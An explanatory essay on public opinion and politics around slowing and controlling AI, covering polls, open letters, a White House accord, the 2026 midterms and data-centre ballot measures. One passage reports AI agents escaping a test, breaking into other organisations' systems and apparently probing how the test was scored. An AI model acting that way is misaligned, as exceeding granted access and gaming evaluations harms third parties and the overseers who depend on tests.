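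The question combines cutting the number of legislators with replacing them with an algorithm, and the first proposal is popular on its own. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters approved a cut in their parliament from 945 elected members to 600, without any proposal to replace them with an algorithm. Some people in the survey may have wanted mainly to get rid of politicians. When the university asked in 2019 about letting AI make important decisions about running the country, only about a quarter of Europeans were in favour.

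The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that surveys people in many countries, reported in 2025 that people tended to trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. That may be a low bar, since 39% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, according to TRT Haber. A user can also ignore a chatbot's advice, whereas an algorithm in parliament would help decide how much tax she pays. Fewer than one in ten Americans in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision even about a loan.

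Still, the European result makes it hard to argue that people reject machine authority whatever the alternative. In Bigman and Gray's surgery study, most people chose the computer once they could see that the doctor failed five times as often. A voter who thinks her parliament usually fails might reason the same way. But she would give up more than the patient does, because she would lose the power to vote out a bad legislator.

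### From the pause letter to the White House accord

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter argued that unelected technology leaders shouldn't decide whether to risk losing control of civilization. No major company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company a few months later.

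Vox reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought that year's poll for the AI Policy Institute showed "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". In October 2025, the institute behind the pause letter went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

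By July 2026 employees in the AI industry were also making the demand, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That same month, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Straits Times reported that neither company knew at first what was happening. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

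These incidents are better evidence about control than any poll. They show that agents can exceed their permissions without their operators knowing. They are weaker evidence that people couldn't have stopped the agents after noticing, which is what the most serious warnings are about.

Those warnings intensified in September. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed, the news agency ANI reported. In 2023, Altman had told the Atlantic that people in liberal democracies should cheer on OpenAI's success because the alternative was authoritarian governments succeeding.

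On 29 September, the day after the AP-NORC poll ended, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so it lacks the legal force a government would need to ensure human control, which eight in ten Americans had just called highly important.

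In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some of them promised to investigate the industry. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for the subpoenas, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Congress can summon executives without the president's agreement, but it would need two-thirds of each house to pass a law over his veto.

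### The case against slowing down

The main argument against a slowdown is that China would continue. If advanced AI brings great military and economic power, a country that pauses could come to depend on the restraint of one that doesn't. Trump has opposed slowing down for this reason. The argument assumes that China wouldn't agree to slow down too, and that the American lead is short enough that a pause would erase it.

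Campaigners can reply that being first is worth nothing if nobody can control what the winner has built. This argument is persuasive if the danger is losing control altogether. It is much less persuasive if advanced systems turn out to be powerful but controllable, because then it matters a great deal which government controls them.

The public seems less moved by this argument than politicians are. In the AP-NORC poll, 45% called competing with China highly important, far fewer than said the same about human control, and the Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos polls gave similar results. But a government could reasonably give competition with China more weight than voters do, because it has access to intelligence reports and would have to explain a military defeat.

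Delay would also postpone any benefits from AI. Supporters expect it to speed up scientific research and improve health care, and even the worried respondents in the CBS News poll were optimistic about scientific advances. AP's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) describes building AI infrastructure as the main driver of American economic growth, so a slowdown could put people out of work well before it saved any jobs.

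Suppose a one-year slowdown delayed new treatments and led to 500,000 deaths. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive matter, and all count equally, the delay would be worth it as long as it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than one in 16,000. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate will think that almost any useful slowdown would do that. A sceptic can answer that slowing the most careful companies would let careless ones catch up, which could easily raise the risk by more than one in 16,000. The calculation depends on a very small change in a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

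Restrictions can also just move the work elsewhere. After American voters approved limits on data centres (the buildings full of computers that run AI), Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). The timing doesn't show that the limits caused the expansion, since companies plan such projects long in advance. Cato, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, accepts that towns may reject data centres but argues that a national ban would harm innovation.

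### Whether the issue moved votes

Before the November elections, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, and the economy ranked first, with 84%. AI was very important to 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34% of those who preferred Republicans.

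In the AP Voter Poll of about 100,000 voters in the 2026 midterms, roughly six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called it a crucial factor in their vote, AP reported. More than half called government corruption a crucial factor, and voters who were very concerned about everyday costs overwhelmingly backed Democrats for the House, according to AP's *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Inflation and anger at Trump would probably have hurt Republicans badly even if nobody had mentioned AI.

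Data centres provide the strongest evidence that AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit them, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Democrats who won in Ohio and Texas had made the issue central to their campaigns, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

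Cato reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the ballot count makes the opposition look more widespread than it was. Some were bans, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules.

Most objections to nearby data centres weren't about controlling AI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres near their homes. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

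Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres symbolise both energy prices and people's fear of being replaced by AI. He may be right about some voters, but people who live beside a noisy data centre can oppose it for the noise alone, whatever they think about superintelligence.

The researchers also found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and background. This doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. Trump strongly supported data centres, so some voters may have turned against data centres because they had already turned against him.

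Campaign money is another test, though not a very good one. Leading the Future, a funding network that wants light federal regulation, backed 48 candidates for Congress, and at least 41 won. Public First, which wants stricter rules, backed 17, and ten won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's record looks better partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had said little about AI.

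The two networks took opposite sides on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, Leading the Future contributed $8 million to the effort against him, and he lost. Manny Rutinel, who had made his work on Colorado's AI law central to his campaign, won a seat in the House. Neither race isolates the effect of AI, because the candidates also differed in many other ways.

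### Who is asking for what

Campaigners, companies and the public all speak of keeping AI under control, but they want different things. The signatories of the 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The nearest evidence of public support for this is a poll by the organisation that published the statement, and in the CBS poll the public didn't want to stop AI. The signatories can fairly claim that most Americans are worried about the pace of AI, but not yet that most want the prohibition.

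The companies' leaders make a different demand, for a slowdown so that government regulation can catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times. Most Americans had followed that news by the time of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, so some of the 55% who welcomed a slowdown may have been agreeing with the companies. They can't all have got the idea from the companies, since most voters already wanted to slow AI down in 2023, when the companies were arguing against it.

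But people can agree with the companies about the pace without trusting them to set it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. In the Future of Life Institute survey, respondents asked who should decide about advanced AI put the companies developing it fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. The White House accord, by contrast, relies mainly on the companies.

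A company can also sincerely ask for regulation that doesn't apply to its current products. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, told Vox in 2023 that OpenAI tended to ask for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which excluded everything it was already selling.

The public also wants things that the open letters hardly mention. People in the AP-NORC poll cared about protecting workers roughly as much as they cared about human control, and their votes on data centres had more to do with water, noise and electricity than with machines escaping human control. These voters had no wealthy network of their own. Amodei helped to fund one network, Public First, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen backed another, Leading the Future. According to NDTV Profit, both openly promote AI, though they disagree about how to regulate it.
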